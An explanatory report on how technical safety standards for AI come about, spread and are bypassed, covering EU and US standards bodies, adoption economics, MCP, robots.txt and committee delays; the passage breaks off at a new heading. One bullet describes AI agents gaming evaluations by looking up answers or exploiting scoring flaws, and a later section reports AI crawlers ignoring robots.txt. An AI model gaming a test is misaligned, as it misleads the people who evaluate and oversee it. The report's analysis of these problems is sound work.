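# When technical safety standards for AI take hold while capabilities grow fast

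## What a technical safety standard is and what it means for one to take hold

A technical standard is a written specification that many organisations can reuse to make, test or manage something. Standards fix the shape of a plug, the impact a cycle helmet must absorb and the steps a laboratory follows in a blood test. The two main international standards organisations set up a committee on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017, and standards bodies and governments have been writing AI standards since then. Some help AI products work together, while others aim to make AI systems safer or their dangers easier to measure. Most are voluntary, and AI changes so fast that a standard can be out of date before many companies have adopted it. The choices of the few companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, can matter more than what a committee writes.

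Definitions of "standard" differ in breadth. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) limit the term to documents that rest on consensus and that a recognised body has approved, in the wording that HZN, Croatia's standards body, reproduces. The US government uses a wider definition, set out in *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Circular A-119), an instruction from the Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies. This definition covers product specifications, test methods, terminology, labels and management practices, whether or not a committee agreed on them, but excludes institutional codes of ethics.

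*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) also distinguishes standards from the many lists of AI principles that companies and governments have issued. The two legal scholars favour private standards as a way to govern AI, and point out that words such as "fairness" and "accountability" give little guidance on how to build or use a system. A useful standard is specific enough that someone can check whether a company followed it.

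### Four kinds of standard

A compatibility standard lets products work together. The USB-C specification, for example, lets a cable from one manufacturer fit a laptop from another. An example in AI is CUDA, the platform programmers use to write software for Nvidia's chips. Mueller and Yoo say it was at one point virtually indispensable for training and running advanced models.

A safety standard aims to reduce harm, whether or not it helps products work together. A helmet standard, for example, improves a rider's chance of surviving a fall but does nothing for compatibility. For AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the information technology committee of ISO and the IEC, lists a technical report on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. The report covers AI inside a safety function, such as a camera system that halts a robot arm when a person comes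 near. It also covers conventional safety devices that guard AI-controlled equipment and the use of AI to design safety functions. A technical report offers information and guidance rather than requirements, and in April 2023 the AI committee agreed to hold a ballot on a companion standard that would set requirements.

An evaluation standard is an agreed way of testing a system and reporting the result. Car makers measure fuel consumption by running each model through the same driving cycle on rollers, so buyers can compare the figures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft guide to evaluating "uplift" from AI and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much better a person can do something, such as break into a computer network, with an AI system than without it.

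A management-process standard applies to an organisation rather than to its product. ISO/IEC 27001, which many companies follow for information security, covers how a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps its defences under review. ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI, and auditors can certify companies against its requirements. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance that covers much of the same ground but offers no certification.

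The kinds overlap. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out a management process but is also partly intended as a safety standard. They differ, however, in how directly they address an AI system's behaviour. An auditor who certifies a management process checks that the company assesses its risks, not that its assessments are correct or that its model is safe. This matters for AI in particular because, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) recounts, standards bodies began with terminology, moved on to management processes, and left more to do on measurement and product testing. They also wrote mostly for AI in general rather than for the most capable models. As a result, the standards that would apply most directly to a frontier model's behaviour were the least developed in 2024.

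### How a standard comes about, and how it becomes binding

A de facto standard becomes common through use, without a formal decision. CUDA, for example, is one company's design, and programmers and customers made it a standard by adopting it. It would not count as a standard under the ISO and IEC definition.

A consensus standard comes from a committee of interested parties. Under Circular A-119, the US government expects such a committee to have open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Balance means that no single interest dominates the decisions. This is hard to achieve in AI, where a few companies employ many of the people who understand the newest systems.

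A mandated standard is one that a law, a regulator or a government purchasing rule requires. Many begin as voluntary standards written by a committee of experts, and someone with authority later makes them binding, or nearly so.

Legislation is the most direct way to make a standard take hold, and the European Union (EU) uses a version of this approach in its AI Act. The Act sets general duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Standards written by CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission compares each standard with the Act and, if the two match, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. The listing creates a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming that a provider who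 follows the standard meets the matching part of the law.

The first AI standard to complete this process was EN 18286, which covers management processes. According to CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17 of the Act, which sets requirements for providers of high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The Commission announced the listing on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. EN 18286 is formally voluntary, but a provider that uses another method to satisfy Article 17 must show compliance without the presumption of conformity. This gives providers a strong reason to follow the standard.

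Standards can also take hold less visibly, through contracts. Under Circular A-119, US federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-written ones in their purchasing and regulation, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Once an agency or a private buyer writes a standard into a contract, a supplier that departs from it is in breach. The federal government has taken a step toward using contracts this way for AI. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement.

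A court can consider a standard even if no statute or contract mentions it. In a negligence suit against a company, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a published standard can serve as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A company that never adopted the standard may still have to explain why it didn't meet it.

### Who checks, and who writes

Conformity assessment means showing that a product or an organisation meets a standard. Circular A-119 lists testing, inspection, certification and the supplier's own declaration among its methods. It also includes accreditation, in which another body confirms that the testers and certifiers are competent. A supplier's declaration is cheap, but only as reliable as the supplier is honest. An outside certifier has less reason to bias the result, though the company under review usually pays the certifier. Conformity assessment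 for AI is new. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported that in autumn 2022 the international AI committee was only just launching a ballot on whether to start a standard for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

That committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO dates it to 2017, the American National Standards Institute administers it, and the national delegations that take part have equal votes. Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, writes the standards that support the AI Act. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 in development. JTC 21's work fell so far behind that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed it up.

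In the United States the main body is NIST, a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department that issues guidance and does not regulate AI companies. It houses CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks as evaluating advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, making voluntary agreements with developers, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The government announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). It got its present name after a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

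The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests advanced models and grew out of an April 2023 government taskforce. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) stresses that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, so their influence on developers depends on expertise and cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to work on shared safety practices.

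### Three tests of whether a standard has taken hold

People often judge a standard by counting its adopters, which is easy but conflates three separate questions, each harder to answer than the last.

The sign-up test is whether companies have adopted the standard by signing it, declaring that they comply or obtaining a certificate. Public records usually show whether they have.

Under the conduct test, a standard has taken hold if companies act differently from how they would have acted without it. This is hard to show because the companies most willing to sign are often those that already do what the standard requires. A developer whose procedures already satisfied ISO/IEC 42001 could obtain a certificate while changing only its paperwork. To find an effect, a researcher has to compare adopters with similar companies that did not adopt the standard, or compare the same companies before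 and after adoption, and then rule out other causes.

A standard passes the harm test if there is less harm than there would have been without it. It can fail even when companies follow it faithfully, because it may require the wrong things. The test is harder to apply to AI when capabilities grow fast. More capable models can do more damage, so harm may rise even while a standard is working well. The worst accidents are also rare, so a few years without one are only weak evidence that a standard works.

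A standard has taken hold only if companies follow it in practice. Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a company can sign up to a standard without following it. Volkswagen obtained certificates for the cars under US emission standards and sold them as compliant. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

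For AI's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, only the sign-up test has a clear answer. The heads of leading US technology companies signed it at the end of September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). They promised internal controls to keep their systems behaving as intended, and outside auditors to confirm that the controls work. The commitment is closer to a pledge than to a technical standard. TechSpot found no mention of penalties, and it appeared that companies could choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. This does not show that the signatories have broken their word. But some already had safety policies, so a company could sign without changing its practice, and outsiders would struggle to tell if it kept its audits private.

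### Four forms of bypass

A company bypasses a standard when it avoids the standard's effect, with or without having adopted it. This happens in four ways.

- *Ignoring it.* The company never adopts the text, or adopts it and carries on as before. Where a standard is voluntary and no buyer, insurer or regulator insists on it, little stands in the way.
- *Outgrowing it.* The technology moves past what the standard's writers had in mind. A test of a chatbot's answers covers only part of the risk once the same model can browse the web, write programs and run them. Nobody has to intend this, and the faster capabilities grow, the sooner it happens.
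- *Gaming its test.* A product scores well without having the quality that the test is there to measure, as Volkswagen's cars did. With AI the developer need not be the one who cheats. An AI agent may look up the answers during a test, or exploit a flaw in the scoring, without anyone at the company having planned it. CAISSI has given the problem a post on its research blog, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.
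- *Moving outside its scope.* The company arranges its business so that the standard no longer applies. EN 18286 concerns providers of high-risk systems under EU law, so a developer could market its product for a purpose that is not on the high-risk list, or stay out of the European market. If a standard takes effect only on release, a developer can also keep a model for internal use.

Outsiders can easily see when a company refuses to adopt a standard, because the company is missing from the list of adopters. They are less likely to notice that a technology has outgrown its standard, or that a product's score comes from gaming the test, because the list stays full and the scores stay high.

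## Why companies adopt some standards unprompted and not others

A company adopts a standard without outside pressure when doing so is profitable. Compatibility standards often are, because each new adopter makes them more useful to everyone else who follows them. Safety standards are usually less profitable, because the company that adopts one bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public.

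### Network effects and expectations

A network effect is the gain each user of a product gets from others using the same product or a compatible one. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of it. A telephone is more useful when its owner can call more people. A popular type of computer attracts more software. Mechanics are easier to find for a common car than for a rare one. The size of the network depends on which products work together. Records play on any maker's stereo, for example, so the owner of an unpopular brand has as many records to choose from as anyone else.

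Buyers have to choose before they know how large each network will become, so they rely on their expectations. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is the product's value to that buyer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have y members. Firms then decide how much to sell. An outcome is an equilibrium only if the networks reach the size buyers expected.

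Suppose two firms sell incompatible products that each cost 3 to make. Without a network, buyers would pay 12 for either product, minus 1 for each unit the two firms sell in total. They will pay 6 more for a product they expect to have five users, and 9 more for one they expect to have nine. If buyers expect the firms to be equal, each firm sells five units at a price of 8. If buyers expect the first firm to take the whole market, it sells nine units at a price of 12, and the second firm cannot sell above cost. Only the buyers' expectations differ between the two cases. A committee's endorsement can therefore affect the outcome even if the committee cannot enforce it, because buyers can use it to judge what other buyers are likely to choose.

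Katz and Shapiro also found that firms, taken together, have less incentive to make their products compatible than would be best for society. The firms pay for compatibility, but buyers keep part of the benefit.

### What it takes to leave an established standard

Network effects also make an established standard hard to replace. Suppose ten users all have an old technology worth 2 to each of them on its own, and a new one is worth 4. Each user also gets 1 for every user of the same technology, including themselves. Each now gets 2 + 10 = 12 and would get 4 + 10 = 14 if everyone switched, but a user who switched alone would get only 4 + 1 = 5.

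| Users who have already moved | Next user's payoff from staying | Next user's payoff from moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 14 |

Once four of the ten users have switched, each remaining user gains by switching. The difficulty is getting the first four to switch. The first user to switch does not get back to 12 until eight have switched.

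Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked when a group gets stuck in this way. If all the users prefer the new technology, know that the others do too, and choose one after another, they all switch, because the first can be confident that the rest will follow. If they are unsure what the others want, each may wait for someone else to go first, and the group can stay on the old technology even though everyone prefers the new one. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

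Farrell and Saloner's later article, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), studies what happens when the change has to be gradual. Early adopters bear most of the temporary disadvantage of incompatibility, which slows the change. The opposite problem, excess momentum, can arise because those who choose the new technology ignore the users they leave behind. In the example, the payoff to the last user of the old technology falls from 12 to 3.

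Chance can decide which technology becomes established. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur's 1983 working paper that led to a well-known 1989 article, models customers who arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Suppose half prefer technology A by 5 points, half prefer B by 5 points, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. At first, customers pick their favourite, so the lead drifts at random. Once either technology is six adopters ahead, which takes 36 arrivals on average, even customers who prefer the other one choose the leader, and its lead can only grow. Arthur calls this lock-in, and the technology that wins may not be the better one.

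Some economists think the theory exaggerates these traps, because the owner of a better technology can pay people to switch. In the ten-user example, the first four users would need payments of slightly more than 7, 5, 3 and 1 to switch, or about 16 in total. The ten users together would gain 20 from the change, so an owner who could recover most of that through its prices would make a profit. This is a good objection where someone owns the new technology, but often nobody owns an open standard, so nobody has the same reason to pay.

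A fast-improving product can also break the trap and displace an established standard. If the new technology's stand-alone value passes 11, a user who switches alone gets more than 12 and doesn't need to wait for the others. If that value starts at 4 and doubles every year, it passes 11 in about a year and a half. With 100 users instead of ten, the threshold rises to 101, which the product passes in under five years, so a tenfold larger installed base (the users already committed to the old technology) delays the switch by only about three years.

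This calculation assumes that the old technology stays the same and that users have to give it up to get the improvement. But users can often get the improvement and keep the old technology too. A laptop maker, for example, can double a machine's speed and keep its USB-C port. Rapid progress threatens a standard mainly when following the standard would limit how much the product can improve.

### The 56K modem war

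Network effects do not always lead companies to the same standard. In early 1997, for example, two groups of manufacturers introduced dial-up modems that could receive data at up to 56 kilobits per second, about 70% faster than the previous generation. US Robotics sold one type, called x2, while Rockwell and Lucent backed the other, K56flex. The two performed equally well, but if a customer's modem and the internet provider's equipment were of different types, the connection fell back to about 33 kilobits per second.

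The theory suggests that providers would converge on one type, and people in the industry expected them to. Americans usually dialled a local number to avoid charges by the minute, so providers competed with others in the same local calling area. *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2006) compares providers' choices across these areas to estimate how each provider's decision depended on those of its local competitors. The more of a provider's competitors had adopted a type, the less likely the provider was to adopt it. Shared local conditions cannot easily explain this. If most modem owners in a town had x2, for example, that would have pushed all the town's providers towards x2.

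The likely reason is that a provider gained by being different. Suppose half of a town's modem owners have each type. Two providers that both choose x2 have to compete for the same half, probably by cutting prices. If they choose different types, each has half the town to itself. A common type would have suited customers better, but no provider had enough reason to bring one about. Many customers put off buying a modem, and sales of both types disappointed their makers.

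The manufacturers blamed the split for their lost sales and turned to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards. The ITU issued a common standard, V.90, in early 1998, and modem sales rose dramatically. No law required anyone to use V.90, but both camps had good reason to adopt it because they had been losing sales without a common standard. Greenstein and Rysman (2004), in *Coordination costs and standard setting*, argued that the usual model of a standards war is misleading here. They focused on the costs of reaching an agreement and on how market events and the ITU negotiations influenced each other.

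### Why safety standards lack this pull

Each modem maker stood to gain from following V.90 once the others did. With a safety standard, a company may do best if its rivals follow the standard and it does not. The table shows an invented example with two AI developers. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
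| **A adopts** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A does not adopt** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to adopt a standard. If B adopts, A gets 8 by adopting and 10 by not adopting. If B does not adopt, A gets 3 by adopting and 5 by not adopting. Either way, A is better off by 2 without the standard, and the same is true for B. So neither adopts and each gets 5, although each would have got 8 if both had adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

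The numbers fit a situation in which adopting the standard leaves a developer worse off by 2 and its rival better off by 5. The rival might benefit because an accident at one company would damage trust in the whole industry or lead to emergency restrictions on everyone. The table leaves out the public, which may have more at stake than either developer.

The two developers face a different problem from the ten users. Once all ten users have moved to the new technology, none of them wants to go back, so a committee can solve their problem by naming a standard and a date. Even if the two developers agreed on a safety standard, each would still gain by ignoring it, unless they expected to deal with each other repeatedly or someone changed the payoffs. Making adoption worthwhile takes a change of just over 2, which could be a fine for companies that don't adopt the standard or a higher price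 from customers for those that do.

Fast growth in capabilities can raise the fine needed to keep companies following a standard. Suppose the standard requires three months of testing before release. The delay does little harm if products barely change in that time, but a developer that waits may lose many of its customers if a rival can release a much better model in those three months. Suppose the payoff for skipping the standard while a rival adopts it rises from 10 to 13. A fine of 2 or 3 would no longer be enough to keep both companies in, and the fine would have to be more than 5.

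Developers take some precautions unprompted because they get part of the benefit. A company that stops its coding agent from deleting customers' files will keep more customers. The strength of this incentive depends on whether customers can tell which products are safe.

### When buyers will pay for safety

If buyers cannot judge quality, good products can disappear from the market. The economist Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that this is a general problem, and that a minimum standard can sometimes help. Suppose three sellers offer products worth 2, 7 and 9 to buyers, at costs of 1, 5 and 7. Buyers cannot tell the products apart, so they will pay no more than the average value, which is 6. The seller of the best product needs at least 7 and leaves. The remaining two products are worth 4.5 on average, which is less than the middle seller's cost of 5, so that seller leaves too. Only the worst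 product remains, and trade in it creates a gain of 1.

Now suppose a minimum standard bans the worst product. The other two are worth 8 on average, which covers both sellers' costs. Both stay in the market, and each sale creates a gain of 2, for a total of 4. Sellers might welcome the standard, because it lets buyers trust all of them.

Leland did not conclude that minimum standards always help. He also found that an industry that writes its own standard is likely to set it too high, because a strict standard keeps out competitors and lets the remaining sellers charge more. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that good quality can be driven out of a market but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. Leland's result depends partly on better sellers having more to gain elsewhere. Metzger found that if they have less to gain elsewhere,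 the market does not always supply too little quality and licensing is not always worthwhile.

D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied milk inspections and deaths in cities between 1880 and 1910, when shoppers could not easily tell whether milk would make them ill (summarized in Cato Institute, 2022). They describe their study as the first evidence that minimum standards can improve consumers' health when quality is hard to judge before purchase. They add that such standards do not help buyers who can judge quality accurately.

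A seller with a safe product may also be able to prove it. Viscusi (1978) showed why certification can spread from the top of the market downwards. In the three-seller example, the best seller gains most from a trusted certificate, because it can then charge up to 9. The other two products are worth 4.5 on average, less than the middle seller's product alone, so the middle seller has a reason to get certified too. Eventually buyers can assume that an uncertified product is the worst one. Car safety works partly like this. Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, has published star ratings since 1997, and carmakers advertise five-star results.

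Reputation can partly substitute for a certificate. In his doctoral thesis, *Consumer Information, Product Quality and Seller Reputation* (1980), Shapiro found that reputation can do much to stop sellers from cutting quality but cannot work perfectly. A seller can save money by cutting corners until buyers notice, which may take years if the product rarely fails.

For AI, this suggests that companies will compete on the kinds of safety that customers can see and that protect them. A business may notice within weeks if an AI agent leaks its data, but it can't easily tell whether the same model would help a stranger build a biological weapon. Better information, such as a certificate, would solve Leland's problem. It would not solve the two developers' problem, because most of the harm would fall on other people and the business might not pay more to prevent it.

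### A protocol that rivals adopted

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a clear case of an AI standard that companies adopted out of self-interest. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as an open specification for connecting AI models to tools and data, such as a calendar, a database or a company's internal files. Without a common protocol, developers need a separate connector for each combination of AI application and tool, so connecting 20 applications to 1,000 tools would take 20,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, or 1,020 in all. MCP also becomes more useful to application developers as more tools support it, and to toolmakers as more applications do.

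Anthropic's competitors adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) within about a year. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The blog also reported 10,000 active servers, which are programs that offer tools through MCP. Developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 97 million times a month. By November 2026, monthly downloads had passed 700 million, according to *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026).

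Downloads are a rough measure of adoption because automated systems may download the same software repeatedly. Server counts can mislead too. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) lists 78,140 servers but has installation figures for only 24,806, and ten servers account for about 65% of measured installations. The number of times AI models call tools through the protocol is a better measure of real use. ChatGPT users' calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

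Several things made MCP easy to adopt. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's quick growth partly to its being open from the start. MCP also met a new need, so it didn't have to win over many users of an older standard. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects. Anthropic gave the new foundation ownership of MCP, so competitors had less reason to fear that Anthropic would later turn the protocol to its own advantage. The foundation had 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

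MCP also kept up with the technology. Its designers first had in mind a single application talking to a program on the same computer. As companies began running it across many machines, the maintainers prepared a revision for July 2026. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) called it the biggest since launch. Each request now carries all the information needed to answer it, so any available machine can respond. Companies that depend on a standard have good reason to help repair it, and *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 people have contributed to the project.

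### A file that AI crawlers ignore

Robots.txt is much older and simpler than MCP. A website's owner uses this text file to list the pages that crawlers, the programs that automatically collect web pages, should not visit. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many internet standards, published a formal version in 2022. A crawler that follows the standard reads the file first and skips the pages listed for it, but the file cannot block a crawler that ignores it.

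Search engines long had a reason to obey robots.txt, because they needed websites' cooperation and websites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. AI developers want the text itself, for training models or answering questions, and a user who gets an answer from a chatbot may never visit the site. A developer that obeys robots.txt loses data that a competitor can collect by ignoring it, while the benefit goes to the website. The incentives are therefore much closer to those of a safety standard than to those of MCP.

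Website owners have been quick to use robots.txt as a defence against AI. In *Consent in Crisis*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) studied the sites behind C4, a large collection of web text used to train models. Within about a year, site owners had used robots.txt to put at least 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources entirely off limits.

Crawlers have complied less. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI developers for access, reported that the share of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers are not typical of the whole web, but academic research has also found noncompliance. For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Taein Kim and colleagues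 varied the instructions on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. Bots were less likely to follow the stricter instructions, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

Some of this is a dispute about what robots.txt covers. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to reach sites that had blocked its declared ones. Perplexity rejected the accusation and argued that an assistant fetching a page at a user's request is not a crawler. If that is right, robots.txt does not apply to the assistant. As AI agents do more of people's browsing, this interpretation would exempt a growing share of AI traffic from a standard that most websites still use.

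Robots.txt has a network effect, but only in its format. Because all websites write the file in the same way, any crawler can read it, but the common format gives crawler operators no added reason to follow the file's instructions.

### Safety standards with a network effect

A few kinds of safety standard become more useful as more companies adopt them, such as a shared format for reporting incidents. If ten developers describe their accidents and near misses in the same way, each can search the records of all ten and spot a pattern that none would have seen alone. However, filing a report can bring bad publicity or a lawsuit, so a company would rather read other companies' reports than publish its own. One remedy is to show the full records only to companies that file reports themselves.

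Shared testing software is another example. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A researcher who writes a test for Inspect can run it on many developers' models, and a developer that supports Inspect can use tests written by others. This makes testing cheaper and results easier to compare. But using Inspect doesn't oblige a developer to publish a bad result or delay a release because of one.

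*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for describing the risks of AI systems, which it likens to a nutrition label. A developer would report at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups of people, the energy the system uses under stated test conditions, and where its training data came from. Software could read the labels, so a buyer could compare many products and a regulator in one country could use a label prepared for another. As more suppliers used the format, buyers would have more reason to build it into their purchasing systems.

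One precedent that Wasi and colleagues cite suggests that a standard may not get started just because it would become more useful as more companies adopted it. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, which helps customers find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. It is more useful when more suppliers provide one, yet Wasi and colleagues attribute its spread to a US executive order and the government purchasing rules that followed. They want AI risk labels to spread in the same way. Someone would still have to check the labels, because a common format would not make the information in them true.

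Companies have the strongest reason to adopt a safety requirement when it is part of a compatibility standard they already want. The July 2026 revision of MCP, for example, tightened the rules on authorisation, which govern how a server checks what an AI application may do. A developer that wants its product to work with everyone else's has a reason to follow those rules even if it cares little about security. This works only for safeguards that the other side of a connection can check. A server can refuse an application that lacks valid credentials, but it can't check whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

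## Why standards committees are slow

The ITU took about a year to settle the dispute over a 56K modem standard. Most formal standards take longer, even when everyone involved wants one. The process gives each interested party several chances to object, which they use to improve the text and to protect themselves.

### From proposal to publication

ISO's procedure is typical of formal standards bodies.

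| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National members vote on starting the project, and several must promise experts | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | No fixed limit |
| Committee | National members comment and the group revises the draft, sometimes more than once | 2 to 4 months a round |
| Enquiry | All ISO members vote and comment | 12 weeks, plus time for translation |
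| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors prepare the document | About 6 weeks |

ISO says developing a standard usually takes about three years. Voting takes less than a year of that, and most of the rest is spent drafting and answering comments. A draft passes the enquiry only if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A minority can therefore stop a draft, so the working group has good reason to satisfy its critics before the vote.

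Deciding by simple majority vote would be quicker than reaching consensus. Mark Nottingham, an engineer who has long worked on internet standards, explains that standards bodies mostly prefer consensus because voting invites gaming and politics. EU law and US purchasing policy also encourage consensus.

CEN and CENELEC follow similar stages, with a 12-week public enquiry and an eight-week formal vote. For EN 18286, the quality management standard, the European Commission's approval and listing in the Official Journal took another three months after adoption.

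### Why members hold out

Farrell and Saloner compared committees with markets in a 1988 article, *Coordination through Committees and Markets*. In their market, a firm commits to a technology and hopes that others will follow. This is quick, but two firms may commit to different technologies. In their committee, the firms negotiate until one gives way, which takes longer but is more likely to produce a common standard. The committee did better overall in their model, even after they accounted for the harm from delay. A mixed system, in which firms could negotiate but also commit on their own, did better still.

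Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Suppose two firms have rival proposals. The firm whose proposal wins gets 100, the other gets 60, and each month of delay costs each firm 2. A firm gains 40 if its rival gives way first, so waiting another month is worthwhile if the rival has at least a 5% chance of giving way in that month. If each firm gives way with a probability of 5% a month, the standoff lasts about ten months on average and costs each firm about 20. Each firm ends up with an average of 60, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. If they had tossed a coin at the start, each would have averaged 80.

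The standoff lasts longer when the gap between winning and losing is larger. If the winner gets 120 and the loser 40, it lasts about 20 months. It is shorter when members lose more from each month of delay. In the original example, raising that loss from 2 to 4 a month cuts the wait to about five months. Rapid technical progress might therefore hurry a committee along, because it makes a late standard worth less to members.

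This pressure works only if delay hurts the members themselves. A company that expects a safety standard to cost it money may gain from every month the committee spends arguing. If most of the harm from having no standard falls on the public, the company has little reason to give way.

Delay can also improve the result. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009; final version 2012) studies firms that know the quality of their own proposals better than anyone else does. A firm with a good proposal has more reason to hold out, so the better proposal tends to win. Suppose the better of two proposals is worth 50 more to everyone combined. A contest that always picks it is worth 25 more on average than a coin toss, which picks it half the time. The contest is worthwhile if the delay reduces the combined value by less than 25.

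Farrell and Simcoe found that either method can produce the better result. A neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. Their argument depends on companies with better proposals holding out longer, but a company may also hold out because it owns patents on its design or because delay does it little harm.

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) points out that delay also gives members time to improve their proposals. In its model, the committee adopts the first proposal that reaches a certain quality. If nobody cares whose proposal wins, or the winner can easily compensate the losers, the committee waits for as long as is best for the group. It waits too long when members care whose proposal wins and compensation is costly. Standards bodies often discourage cash payments, partly for fear of antitrust lawsuits, so members usually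 have to offer design compromises or cheap patent licences instead.

### What happened when business came to the internet's standards body

Simcoe tested this model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986 as a group of mostly academic and government researchers. As the internet became a business, companies joined to influence standards that could affect their products. People from private organisations made up about half of participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. One working group on instant messaging received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL, which were then competing for that market.

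The IETF's records are public, so Simcoe could follow 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 from their first version to their last. Drafts that became standards took 774 days on average. The average rose from 490 days for those submitted in 1993 to 1,002 days for those from 2001. That increase alone does not show that companies were responsible, since the technology may have become more complicated.

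Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of email domains on each working group's mailing list that belonged to businesses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents, which go through the same review, often in the same working group. The IETF does not endorse these documents as standards, so companies have less reason to fight over them. If complexity or slow reviewers caused the delay, both kinds of document should have slowed down together.

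Simcoe estimated that each additional percentage point of business participation in the working groups added about 7.8 days to the time standards took, compared with documents off the standards track. Business participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when he compared documents only within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for the possibility that authors moved controversial drafts off the standards track. These estimates imply an extra delay of about five months to a year.

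The effect was strongest for standards close to the applications people used, where innovation was fastest and companies had more proprietary technology to protect. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took a further three to six months. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise because they could not offer patent licences or promise to back a rival's proposal in another committee.

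Simcoe does not claim that the delays were wasteful. In earlier versions of the study, standards that took longer also received more citations. The extra time may have improved them, or people may have argued longer over the standards that mattered most. His evidence comes from compatibility standards, where companies compete to have their design chosen. In a safety committee, they are more likely to disagree about how strict the standard should be. The eight-month figure may not apply to AI, but the reason for the delay probably does, because companies also have a great deal of money at stake in what AI standards require.

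### How far AI moves during the wait

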